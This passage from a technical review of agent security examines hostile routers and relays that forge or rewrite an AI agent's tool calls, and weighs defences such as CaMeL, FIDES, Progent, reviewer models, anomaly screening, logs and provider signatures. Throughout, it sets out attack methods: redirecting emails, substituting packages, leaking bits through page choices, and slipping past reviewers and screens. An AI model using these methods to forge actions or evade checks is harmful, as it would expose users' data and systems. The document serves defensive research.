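Han sorts attack results into four classes: the model refuses, the model starts and then stops, the model complies but the agent's own controls block the action, or the attack succeeds. An attacker who forges the tool call removes the first two possibilities, so a model's high refusal rate is no evidence of safety against a hostile endpoint. Han also records traffic at a gateway between the agent and the model because neither the agent nor the attacker in that study controls it, but a hostile router would occupy the same position.

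Luo and colleagues measured refusals while their relay was rewriting responses. With the model MiniMax-M2.5 on the ASB benchmark, they report a refusal rate of 53.8% and an attack success rate of 99.4%. If these rates cover the same runs, at least 53.2% of the runs included both a refusal and a successful attack.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), moves much of the defence out of the model. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program and makes its tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts work together:

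1. A privileged model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from a document or email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, with a tag that it can use to track where the value came from.
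5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs security policies, which are Python functions that check these tags.

As *SPA* (2026) explains, the planner never sees the values produced while the program runs, so instructions hidden in an email can't change the program, but they can still change a value. For example, if the program uses the quarantined model to extract a phone number from an email, the model might return the attacker's number. The tags and policies are meant to control what the program can do with such a value.

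Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of a sales report to manager@company.example. An honest planner might write:

```python
report = read_file("sales-report.txt")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this report.", report)
send_email(to="manager@company.example", body=summary)
```

The user has set a provenance rule that allows an email only if the recipient's address comes from the planner's program, not from a file or message. If the report contains a hidden instruction to send it to PLACEHOLDER-ADDRESS, the quarantined model might write a misleading summary, but the email will still go to the manager.

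*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) uses email to show what these checks add to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail can't stop an agent from following an injected instruction to send confidential data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can check where the data in each call came from.

### When the endpoint writes the program

The interpreter and its policies can run on the user's machine, but the planner usually runs behind an endpoint. An attacker who controls that endpoint can change the last line of the program:

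```python
send_email(to="PLACEHOLDER-ADDRESS", body=summary)
```

The interpreter correctly records that the address came from the planner's program, and the provenance rule allows the email. The rule fails because it treats an address from the planner as if the user had supplied it. A fixed list of recipients would stop this email. If the user allows the agent to write only to the manager and two colleagues, the interpreter refuses the call because PLACEHOLDER-ADDRESS isn't on the list.

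CaMeL's formal guarantees don't help with this change either. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a CaMeL-style agent and uses a property called noninterference, which means that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that the system treats as trusted. In simplified form, if V(p, u) stands for the trusted values when program p runs on untrusted data u, then

V(p, u) = V(p, u′) for any u and u′

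The program p is the same on both sides. When a hostile endpoint replaces p with its own program, the guarantee protects that program from interference by a third party's email.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a web browser, assumes that the attacker can't access or modify the planner. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, CaMeL assumes a trusted request and correct policies, and may still leak information through side channels or combinations of permitted data flows.

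A hostile planner could build such a leak on purpose. Its program might open one public web page if a confidential file mentions a loss and a different page if it doesn't. Anyone who can see which page the agent opened learns whether the file mentions a loss, and n such choices can reveal up to n bits of information.

The interpreter also becomes a target, because a hostile endpoint supplies the code it runs, whereas the attacker in a prompt injection attack supplies only data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that restricted Python inherits features like reflection (a program's ability to examine and change itself), which prevent strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. Such a language would also give a hostile planner fewer ways to escape the interpreter's controls.

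#### Using a different endpoint for each model

CaMeL's two models can use different endpoints. A user could run the planner locally or through a direct connection to a trusted provider, and use a cheaper router only for the quarantined model. Most of CaMeL's protection should still hold if that router is hostile, because CaMeL is designed on the assumption that the quarantined model may give bad answers.

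The interpreter would need to tag every answer from that router as untrusted, even when the model's input was a trusted document. Otherwise, the attacker could return false text that inherits the document's trusted tag. The router would still read every document it received. This arrangement follows from the design, but nobody appears to have tested it.

#### CaMeL against a hostile relay

Luo and colleagues tested CaMeL against their relay on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. The model was Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares CaMeL with two prompt-based defences. Delimiters mark the boundaries of untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's task after that text.

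| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 87.2% (with no attack) |
| Delimiters | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Sandwiching | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| CaMeL | 50.1% | 37.9% |

CaMeL stopped only slightly more attacks than the two simple prompts, and the agent completed far fewer of the user's tasks. The agent completed none of the travel tasks, yet 63.1% of the attacks in that set succeeded. By contrast, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that against prompt injections on the same benchmark, CaMeL is substantially more secure than prompt sandwiching and Spotlighting, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

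Delimiters and sandwiching affect only the model. They probably helped because the relay changed one field and left the rest of the work to the honest model, so anything that changed the model's behaviour could also affect the attack. An attacker who wrote the whole response wouldn't depend on the model, so the reductions in the table are weak evidence of protection against a more capable attacker. CaMeL's lower figure may also partly reflect tasks that failed before the attack could finish, because the averages don't separate those failures from calls that a policy blocked.

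No published work appears to test FIDES or Progent against a hostile endpoint, so conclusions about them have to come from their designs. Such gaps are common. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) identified 660 attack-safeguard pairs in 98 sources on agent security and found that only 278 of them (42%) had been directly assessed.

### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also uses a planner and a quarantined model, but its planner chooses tool calls one at a time instead of writing a whole program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels data. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. Data made from two sources is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read the result.

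If a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Before each tool call, a policy engine can apply two rules:

- **Integrity:** a call with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, can run only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** a call that sends data to a set of recipients R can run only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data.

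FIDES labels a model's response by combining the labels of everything that went into the request:

label(response) = label(history) ⊔ label(tool list)

At the start of a task, the history usually contains only the system prompt and the user's request, which FIDES labels trusted and public by default. A forged response at that point gets the same label, so the integrity rule accepts the attacker's address.

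The confidentiality rule can still stop the sales report from reaching that address. Suppose the report's label allows only the user and the manager to read it. The owner of PLACEHOLDER-ADDRESS is neither, so the policy engine blocks the email. The attacker can't add a reader by changing the response, because code on the user's side attaches the label when a tool reads the report.

This rule doesn't protect against text the attacker invents. A forged email asking a colleague to pay a false invoice might contain no confidential data, so it would satisfy both rules. It would also pass a check against a fixed recipient list if the colleague were on it.

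#### What the endpoint can read

Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker can't observe requests to the model or its responses. A hostile endpoint reads all of them, so the confidentiality rule may block an email containing text that the attacker already has.

Data in a variable stays private only while it remains on the user's side. FIDES lets the planner inspect a variable, which puts its contents in the conversation and therefore in the next request. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid data in variables because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. They also didn't check policies before sending requests to the model, because they considered those requests harmless.

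Their design allows a check at that point. A client could treat the endpoint as one of the recipients and include data in a request only if the endpoint is in S. This would keep a payroll file private, but the model couldn't help with anything in the file.

#### Changing the trust label

A client could instead label every response from the endpoint as untrusted. The integrity rule would then block every consequential call, and the agent could do little except read and answer questions.

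Under a narrower approach, the client would trust only values it can find in the user's message or in records the endpoint can't change. In the email example, the client could confirm that the user typed the manager's address and reject PLACEHOLDER-ADDRESS. If the user had written only "my manager", the client would need to check an address book. Neither method verifies the body of the email, which the attacker could still write.

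FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, so that untrusted text can pass only one bit to the planner. This relies on constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can generate and usually runs on the same servers as the model. A client that doesn't trust the endpoint has to check for itself that the answer is only "yes" or "no", and even then the attacker can choose which answer the client receives.

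#### The published results

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic planner. FIDES reduced the number to 21 without policy checks and to zero with them. When there was no attack, FIDES with policy checks completed between 41.0% and 59.0% of user tasks in each of the four areas, compared with 70.0% to 98.8% for the basic planner.

The policy checks that stopped the last 21 injections run outside the model, so they would run the same way against a hostile endpoint. But the tests assumed a trusted model, and the integrity rule relied on that assumption to label the model's responses. The result of zero successful injections therefore does not apply to a hostile endpoint.

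### Progent and its policies

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tool names and arguments instead of labels. People write fixed "generic" policies, while a model writes a separate policy for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the policies and blocks any call that no rule allows.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a solver checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies

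A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that adds no permissions takes effect automatically. Any other update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the agent's permissions can't grow without approval. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

This protection depends on the first policy. If the model that writes it is behind a hostile endpoint, the attacker can start with a policy that lets the agent email anyone and never need to expand it. The solver only compares one policy with another and cannot check either against the user's request. In three of the four configurations that Shi and colleagues compared, Progent accepts the first policy automatically. In the fourth, a person reviews it and every later expansion, and might notice that it is too broad.

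The client could also get its policies from a model on a separate, trusted connection. A forged call would then have to fit a policy the attacker didn't write. ePCA, the guardrail by Wu and colleagues, avoids the problem because its safety rules are fixed in advance.

#### Policies written by people

A policy written by a person still binds the agent when the endpoint is hostile, but small differences in wording matter. These two generic rules, simplified from Progent's notation, both seem to limit email to the manager:

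```text
allow send_email when to in {manager@company.example}
forbid send_email when not (to in {manager@company.example})
```

Progent applies the generic policy first. If that policy neither explicitly allows nor explicitly forbids a call, Progent applies the task policy. An email to PLACEHOLDER-ADDRESS doesn't match the first rule, so Progent applies the task policy, which the attacker may have written. The second rule explicitly forbids the email, and the task policy can't override it.

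Shi and colleagues state that a task policy can never allow a call that the generic policy doesn't allow. Under their algorithm, this is true only if every call the generic policy doesn't mention counts as allowed. The safe choice is to write the recipient list as a prohibition. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people can easily get wrong.

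#### What the tests assumed

The attacker in Progent's tests can control anything a tool returns but can't change the user's request, the model or its system prompt. Under these conditions, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

The ASB tests used no generic policies, so the whole reduction came from policies written by a model. That reduction could disappear if the attacker wrote the policies. Shi and colleagues also wrote rules by hand for ASB, which cut the attack success rate to 0%. Those rules would block the same calls from a hostile endpoint, but the attacker could choose calls that the rules allow.

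How a user installs Progent also affects what it can block. In library mode, a developer adds the checks to the agent's own code, where they can cover its built-in tools. In proxy mode, the user points the agent's model and tool-server addresses at Progent's proxy, with no change to the agent. Proxy mode can't protect built-in tools that bypass the tool servers. In a coding agent, these may include the shell and the file editor, the tools a forged call would most likely use.

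## Detecting forged calls by review, anomaly screening and logs

A reviewer, either a person or a second model, decides whether a call should run and may notice a forgery that fixed rules missed. Anomaly screening software flags unusual-looking calls before they run. Logs only record calls for investigators to search later. All three methods work only from the response the client received.

### Approval by a person

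A client that asks for approval before running a command shows the user the command, often with the model's explanation. A hostile endpoint can write both, so the user can catch a substituted package only by checking its name against something the endpoint didn't write, such as the build log.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. These criteria are sensible, but an attacker who reads the whole conversation can choose a call that fits the task and seems minor.

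Even an accurate approval prompt may not give the user enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agent misuse. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run.

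#### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the closest available test of whether people would catch a forged call. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the one the model had requested, so the prompt resembled a forged call.

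The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

Anthropic published the study to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier model judges whether each call is safe. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and a real attacker would probably choose a less obvious command. The percentage may differ in other settings, but relying on users to catch most forged calls would be unwise.

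Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Most permission requests are harmless, and a plan gives the user more to disagree with, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

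People who check code carefully may not check actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents skipped close review more often than others, but this may be because heavy users hear about more incidents. The sample was not random, and the developers reported their own habits.

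Many forged calls would run without a person reviewing them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Task failure is also an unreliable warning. When Fu and colleagues replaced one response per run with a forged call, the agents' task success fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

A better approval prompt would show facts that the client works out for itself, such as the exact change to a file, the full path, or the name of a package the project has never used, and leave out the endpoint's explanation. This wouldn't prevent approval fatigue, but the attacker couldn't reword what the user reads.

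### A second model on a separate path

Using a model to review commands avoids the problem of fatigue. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed.

That result depends on a connection between the client and the reviewing model that no one tampers with. The built-in review modes that Fu and colleagues tested stopped no forged calls. They sent their review requests through the same router as all other traffic, so the router could tamper with the verdict.

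Fu and colleagues then tried external reviewers, which the client reached through official endpoints that bypass the router. The reviewer received a brief on the current task and the recent tool calls, and judged each pending call in two stages modelled on Claude Code's review. The first stage leaned heavily towards blocking and made no exception for what the user may have wanted. The second reconsidered the flagged calls and handled exceptions, but overriding a block required the user's explicit confirmation.

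The table shows the share of 1,200 forged calls that each reviewer denied at each level of tampering. The figure in brackets is the wrong-block ratio, the share of all blocked calls that were legitimate.

| Reviewer | Substitution (L1) | Append (L2) | Rewritten text (L3) | Regenerated response (L4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% (21.1%) | 48.3% (24.9%) | 41.8% (24.0%) | 39.8% (25.9%) |
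| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% (9.0%) | 42.4% (13.9%) | 41.5% (12.9%) | 39.1% (14.3%) |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% (41.0%) | 40.3% (49.2%) | 42.8% (53.2%) | 44.4% (51.7%) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% (14.9%) | 51.1% (15.8%) | 51.8% (20.4%) | 50.8% (19.6%) |

The reviewers denied between 39.1% and 64.4% of the forged calls, so more than a third got through even in the best case. Most did better than the allowlist tested in the same experiment, which denied between 30.8% and 44.1%. At L2, however, the allowlist denied more forged calls than DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Kimi did.

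The reviewers' scores fell most between L1 and L2, where the router rewrites no text. From L2 to L4, Qwen's score hardly changed and Kimi's rose, so better disguises don't seem to explain the drop. A forged call may be easier to spot when it arrives alone than when it follows a legitimate one. The allowlist's scores also changed without explanation, so the experiment may also have counted calls differently at different levels.

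#### Calls that no reviewer received

Calls to the file-editing tool never triggered a review. Edits made up 49 of the 400 forged calls, so a reviewer that denied everything it received could have scored at most 351/400, or 87.8%. Excluding the edits raises the range from 39.1%–64.4% to about 45%–73%.

This gap matters more than its size suggests because the forged change to the login code in the earlier policy example is an edit, so the reviewer would never have received it. Neither the policy engine nor the sandbox stopped that change, and review is one of the few remaining ways to catch such a change before it takes effect.

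The reviewers also allowed every call that started a subagent, a second agent that takes on part of the task. The calls a subagent makes therefore need their own review.

#### How much better review could get

A reviewing model can do better than these scores. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, similar to what Fu and colleagues did. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the environment it was protecting, the classifier missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, but in a set that Anthropic had never had access to, the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

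The two results can't be compared directly because the attacks differ. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' forged calls introduce bugs, which may look like ordinary programming mistakes. Still, the context a reviewer is given seems to make a large difference. When the endpoint is hostile, that context should come from the user's request and the client's own observations, since the attacker may have written the agent's earlier explanations.

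An external reviewer also needs its own connection and credential. A user who chose a router because the official provider is unavailable in their country may not be able to get either. Someone who chose it to save money could pay for a small model to review calls, but the reviewing provider would receive parts of the project too. The reviewer judges whether a call seems harmful, not whether the model produced it, so it would pass a harmless-looking forgery and could block a genuine but risky command.

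### What the wrong-block ratio measures

The wrong-block ratio (WBR) is easy to confuse with a false-positive rate. Let B be the number of legitimate calls a reviewer blocked, M the number of forged calls it blocked and N the total number of legitimate calls. Then

WBR = B / (B + M)

false-positive rate = B / N

The WBR is the probability that a blocked call was legitimate, whereas the false-positive rate is the probability that a legitimate call gets blocked. A reviewer that blocks very few legitimate calls could still have a high WBR if it also blocks few forged ones.

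DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, blocked 74 legitimate calls at both L1 and L3. Its WBR still rose from 9.0% to 12.9% because it caught only 498 forged calls at L3, compared with 745 at L1.

The WBR also depends on how common attacks are. Every run in the experiment included a forged call, a far higher rate than most developers would face. If only one run in 100 had included one, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had behaved as it did at L1, it would still have blocked about 74 legitimate calls in 1,200 runs, but only about seven forged ones. Its WBR would have been about 91% instead of 9%.

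The number of legitimate calls blocked per run may be more informative for someone deciding whether to use a reviewer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked a legitimate call about once every 16 runs at L1. Kimi blocked 582 at L3, about one every two runs, and at L3 and L4 it blocked more legitimate calls than forged ones.

### Anomaly screening

Anomaly screening takes less compute than review by a model. The screen that Liu and colleagues tested scores each returned tool call on features the client can measure locally, including patterns common in risky shell commands and the entropy of the arguments. Entropy measures how random text looks, and it tends to be high in encoded or scrambled text. The client flags calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

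*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that when the screen flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, it caught 89.0% of ordinary payload injections, 50.0% of package substitutions and 50.9% of conditionally delivered attacks. The last figure presumably reflects the particular calls in that test, since making an attack conditional doesn't change what the call looks like. With false positives limited to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost no package substitutions.

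As in the policy gate test, scripts generated all the calls, so real traffic could give different rates. Liu and colleagues consider the screen weaker than the gate and mainly useful for deciding which calls to review first. *The Cost of Proxies* adds that the screen works much less well against attackers who know about it.

#### Why ordinary-looking calls pass

A screen can separate two calls only if they differ in some feature it measures. Let φ(a) be the list of features for a call a, and let D be the rule that turns those features into an alarm. For a legitimate call a and a forged call b,

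if φ(a) = φ(b), then D(φ(a)) = D(φ(b))

The screen flags both or neither, whatever the threshold. Replacing one package name with another barely changes an installation command's length, structure or randomness, which probably explains the poor results on package substitutions.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns finding unapproved agents on company computers, demonstrates this with an agent and its "behavioural twin". Both run the same script in the same shell with the same pattern of network connections, and they differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that ignores the identity of the service cannot tell them apart.

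*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in a detector meant to catch agents leaking stored data. The detector looked only at the order of operations, so it flagged harmless sessions whenever the agent recalled something from memory and then sent an email. An agent does this when it emails a deadline to its own team. The legitimate and harmful versions differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored by design.

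Adding the recipient, host or package name to the features would help, but the client would then need a list of acceptable names, much like the one a policy engine uses and with the same gaps.

In *When Alignment Isn't Enough*, an earlier version of their paper on response rewriting, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence based on timing, which doesn't depend on what the call contains. This is plausible for attacks that need an extra model call. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an average turn took 22 to 30 seconds when the router appended a call and 38 to 50 seconds when a model also rewrote the text. These times include the agent's own work, so they don't isolate the delay from tampering. Changing a single field takes almost no time, and a user who has always used the same router doesn't know how fast an untampered response would be.

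#### How many alarms are real

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for the policy gate, that one tool call in 10,000 is forged. Nobody has measured the real rate. Suppose also that every forged call is an ordinary payload injection and that the screen performs as it did in the test, catching 89% of forged calls and flagging 6.7% of legitimate ones. In a million calls:

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
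| Forged | 100 | 89 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 66,993 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 67,082 |

Only 89 of the 67,082 alarms are for forged calls, so a developer would investigate roughly 750 alarms for each forged call found.

Even at the stricter setting, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 43.5%, the screen raises about 10,000 alarms, of which only 0.43% are real, and it misses more than half of the forged calls. For half of the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6.7% to about 0.009%.

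False alarms also add to approval fatigue. An agent that makes 200 legitimate tool calls a day would trigger about 13 false alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that interrupts every build will lose its users' trust within a day.

Alarms are more likely to be real when there is already a reason to suspect the router. If a router forges one call in 100, about 12% of alarms are real. An investigator could reasonably check every alarm in that router's past traffic without making developers stop work, but would need a record of the traffic.

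### Append-only transparency logs

The third client-side defence that Liu and colleagues tested is an append-only transparency log. The client can add entries to it but can't change or remove old ones. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, each entry records the request, the response, the router's address, details of the TLS connection and a hash of the raw response. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes.

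The log doesn't block anything, but it helps once someone learns that a router or package was malicious. An investigator can then search for every session that used it, find the commands that ran and decide which machines to rebuild. After a compromise like LiteLLM's, such a log could show which sessions went through an affected gateway while it was running the malicious version.

A log also helps after secret exfiltration, even though copying a secret leaves no trace in the response. The user can look up which credentials passed through the router and replace them. The client needs to log only a label or hash for each credential, or the log becomes another place to steal them from.

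#### Keeping the record intact

A common way to make changes to a log detectable is to link its entries with hashes. If mₙ is the n-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ again means "followed by", then each entry's hash is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ mₙ)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest hash needs to be kept somewhere else. A forged call can run commands on the machine that holds the log, so a separate server that accepts new entries and refuses deletions is safer than a file in the developer's home folder. The client also has to log each response before it executes the call, or the forged command could stop the client from recording the response.

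Liu and colleagues found that each log entry took up about 1.26 kilobytes, so a million entries would need about 1.26 gigabytes. Full records of a coding agent's traffic would need far more. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the agents used at least 18,600 tokens per turn on average, or roughly 70 kilobytes of text. Much of this is conversation history that the client resends each time, so a log could store only the new messages.

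#### What the log leaves out

The log contains r̃, the response the client received, not r, the response the provider sent. If an entry includes a harmful command, the investigator can tell which router delivered it to the client, but not whether that router, another router further along the chain, or the model itself wrote it. Likewise, the log contains each request as the client sent it, not as it reached the provider.

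An investigator could send a logged request directly to the provider, but this wouldn't settle whether the original call was forged, because a model may give different answers to the same request. Fu and colleagues replayed recorded responses in their experiments for this reason.

The provider's own records could show whether a tool call was forged, if the provider kept them and agreed to share them. The investigator would have to compare the tool calls themselves rather than response hashes, because an honest router may reformat a response, which changes its hash. The right record could also be hard to find, since a router sends requests under its own accounts and the provider may not know who the user is.

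A log is also weak evidence in a dispute with the router's operator. The TLS details show which server the client reached, but both sides hold the keys that protect the data, so the client could have invented the response. To verify the response, an outsider would need something that only the provider could have made. Public logs of approved router software serve a different purpose, letting a client check what code a router is running.

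## Provider signatures on tool calls

A digital signature could prove who wrote a tool call, which a log can't. If the provider signed its tool calls, the client could check the signature before running each call and reject any that someone had changed on the way. The mathematics is decades old, but it is harder to decide what to sign, handle routers that change messages for legitimate reasons, and persuade providers to take part.

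### How a digital signature works

The provider generates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It can use the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't produce a signature for a different one.

RSA, an older signature scheme, shows how this works with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 2, the provider raises it to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

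2⁷ = 128, and 128 mod 33 = 29

The signature is 29. The client raises it to the power 3 and again takes the remainder:

29³ = 24,389, and 24,389 mod 33 = 2

The result matches the message, so the client accepts it. If a router changes the message to 5, the check still gives 2, so the client rejects it. To sign 5, the router needs the private key, which it could work out by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. RSA-3072, a version in real use, replaces 33 with a number of about 925 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in practice.

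Real messages are longer, so the provider signs a hash of the message. The provider computes σ = Sign(sk, m) from its private key sk and the message m, and the client accepts only if Vrfy(pk, m, σ) = 1, where pk is the provider's public key. Xie and colleagues give the usual security requirement that an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice still has only a negligible chance of forging one on a new message.

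### What the provider has to sign

The provider's signature has to tie each tool call to one request from one client. If it covered only the command `npm install example-package`, a router couldn't change the package name, but it could save the signed command and deliver it weeks later in another project. The router's operator could also open an ordinary account with the provider, ask the model to call run_command with PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND, and pass the signed call to a victim.

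For the failing build, the signed message might look like this:

```text
provider:      provider.example
model:         example-model
request-hash:  HASH-OF-THE-REQUEST
nonce:         RANDOM-VALUE-FROM-THE-CLIENT
signed-at:     2026-10-01T12:00:00Z
call 1:        run_command {"command": "npm install example-package"}
stop-reason:   tool_use
```

The nonce is a random value that the client uses once. The client includes it in the request, and the provider copies it into the signed message.

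| Signed field | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Tool name | Swapping one tool for another |
| Arguments | Replacing example-package with PLACEHOLDER-PACKAGE |
| Number and order of calls | Adding, dropping or reordering calls |
| Stop reason | Keeping the agent loop running after the model has finished |
| Model | Passing off a cheaper model's answer as the requested model's |
| Request hash | Reusing a call from another conversation, or altering the request |
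| Nonce | Replaying an old answer to an identical request |
| Time | Delivering a signed answer long after the provider made it |

The nonce and the request hash work only as a pair. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, notes that a router can read the client's nonce and attach it to a different request. The provider would then return a valid signature containing the victim's nonce, and only the request hash would reveal the switch. The client also has to choose the nonce, because it couldn't tell whether a nonce chosen by the provider came from an earlier exchange. Flores recommends using the time field to reject any signature made more than five minutes before the response arrived.

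The model field helps only if the expected model is known in advance, and some routers choose the model themselves. *VeriRouter* (2026) offers a way to verify this routing without revealing the router's private data. It adds 4.08 seconds if the router chooses a model on every turn, or 0.11 seconds if it keeps one model for the whole session.

All these fields assume an honest signer, since a provider that signs a malicious call produces a valid signature.

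### A scheme tested on a working relay

Luo and colleagues built a signing scheme called sign-c. It puts a signing gateway in front of the model and a small program, the shim, beside the agent on the user's machine. The developer points the agent at the shim, so neither the agent nor the model's API needs to change. Each turn has four steps:

1. The shim signs the agent's request with its own key and sends it to the relay.
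2. The gateway checks that signature, passes the request to the model and signs the response.
3. The relay forwards the response with its signature.
4. The shim recomputes the signed values from its own copy of the request and the response it received. If they match, it passes the response to the agent. Otherwise, it rejects the response with an error that distinguishes altered tool calls, an altered request and a replayed turn.

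The gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t is the turn, q is the request, c is the field that determines the agent's next action and H is a hash function. The function κ reduces a response to its tool calls, in order, and its stop reason. For each call it keeps the identifier, name and arguments. The shim lets the agent act only if

Vrfy(pk, b, σ) = 1 and b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q′)), H(κ(c′))⟩

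where q′ and c′ are the request and action field as the shim has them.

The session and turn replace a nonce. The signed values don't include a timestamp or the name of the model that answered. The shim detects a switch to another provider because the signature no longer verifies against the expected key, but it wouldn't detect a switch between two models that share a key.

An optional layer encrypts the message between the shim and the gateway, except for routing fields such as the model name. Without this layer, the relay can still copy secrets.

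#### Results

On AgentDojo, sign-c cut the success rate of the relay's attack from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of the user's tasks, down from 87.2% with neither an attack nor a defence. Luo and colleagues don't explain the loss, most of which came from the Slack tasks.

They also replayed 353 altered solutions from APPS, a programming benchmark, and 58 altered fixes to Django. The shim rejected all of them. None of the content-based detectors they tried caught more than 30% of the APPS edits or 9% of the Django ones.

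The perfect scores are not very surprising, because any change to a signed field changes its hash. They show that the software works as designed. The false rejection rate is a better test, and the shim rejected none of 694 untampered AgentDojo responses. If those responses were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43% (the 95% upper limit), or nearly one false rejection a day for an agent making 200 calls daily.

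The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model took to respond. The gateway's signing step took about two-thirds of this added time. Signing and checking the request took roughly another 0.16 milliseconds. The scheme uses Ed25519, a signature algorithm that ran 56 times faster than RSA-3072 in these tests, so computing time is not a serious objection.

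Luo and colleagues ran the tests on New API, but they operated both the relay and the signing gateway. No provider took part.

#### What signing would block

Liu and colleagues also call for provider-signed responses. Xie and colleagues conclude that response integrity needs to move to a party the client can trust. Signatures would stop every attack class in that study except secret exfiltration.

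### Two other designs

Luo and colleagues criticise other signing proposals for signing the raw message, because the signature breaks when a relay reformats it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a signed statement that a provider could add to existing model APIs. Flores adapts the signatures that mail servers use to authenticate email.

| | Luo and colleagues | Guan | Flores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Signed | Signed | Signed if not streamed; otherwise depends on the provider |
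| Text for the user | Not signed | Signed | Signed |
| Request | Hash of a reduced form | Hash of fields the client selects | Hash of the exact request |
| Protection against replay | Session and turn | Optional nonce | Random identifier from the client |
| Reordered fields or changed spacing | Signature stays valid | Signature stays valid | Signature fails |

Guan tested AEX only on a simulated provider, where checking a simple response took about half a millisecond.

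### Streamed responses

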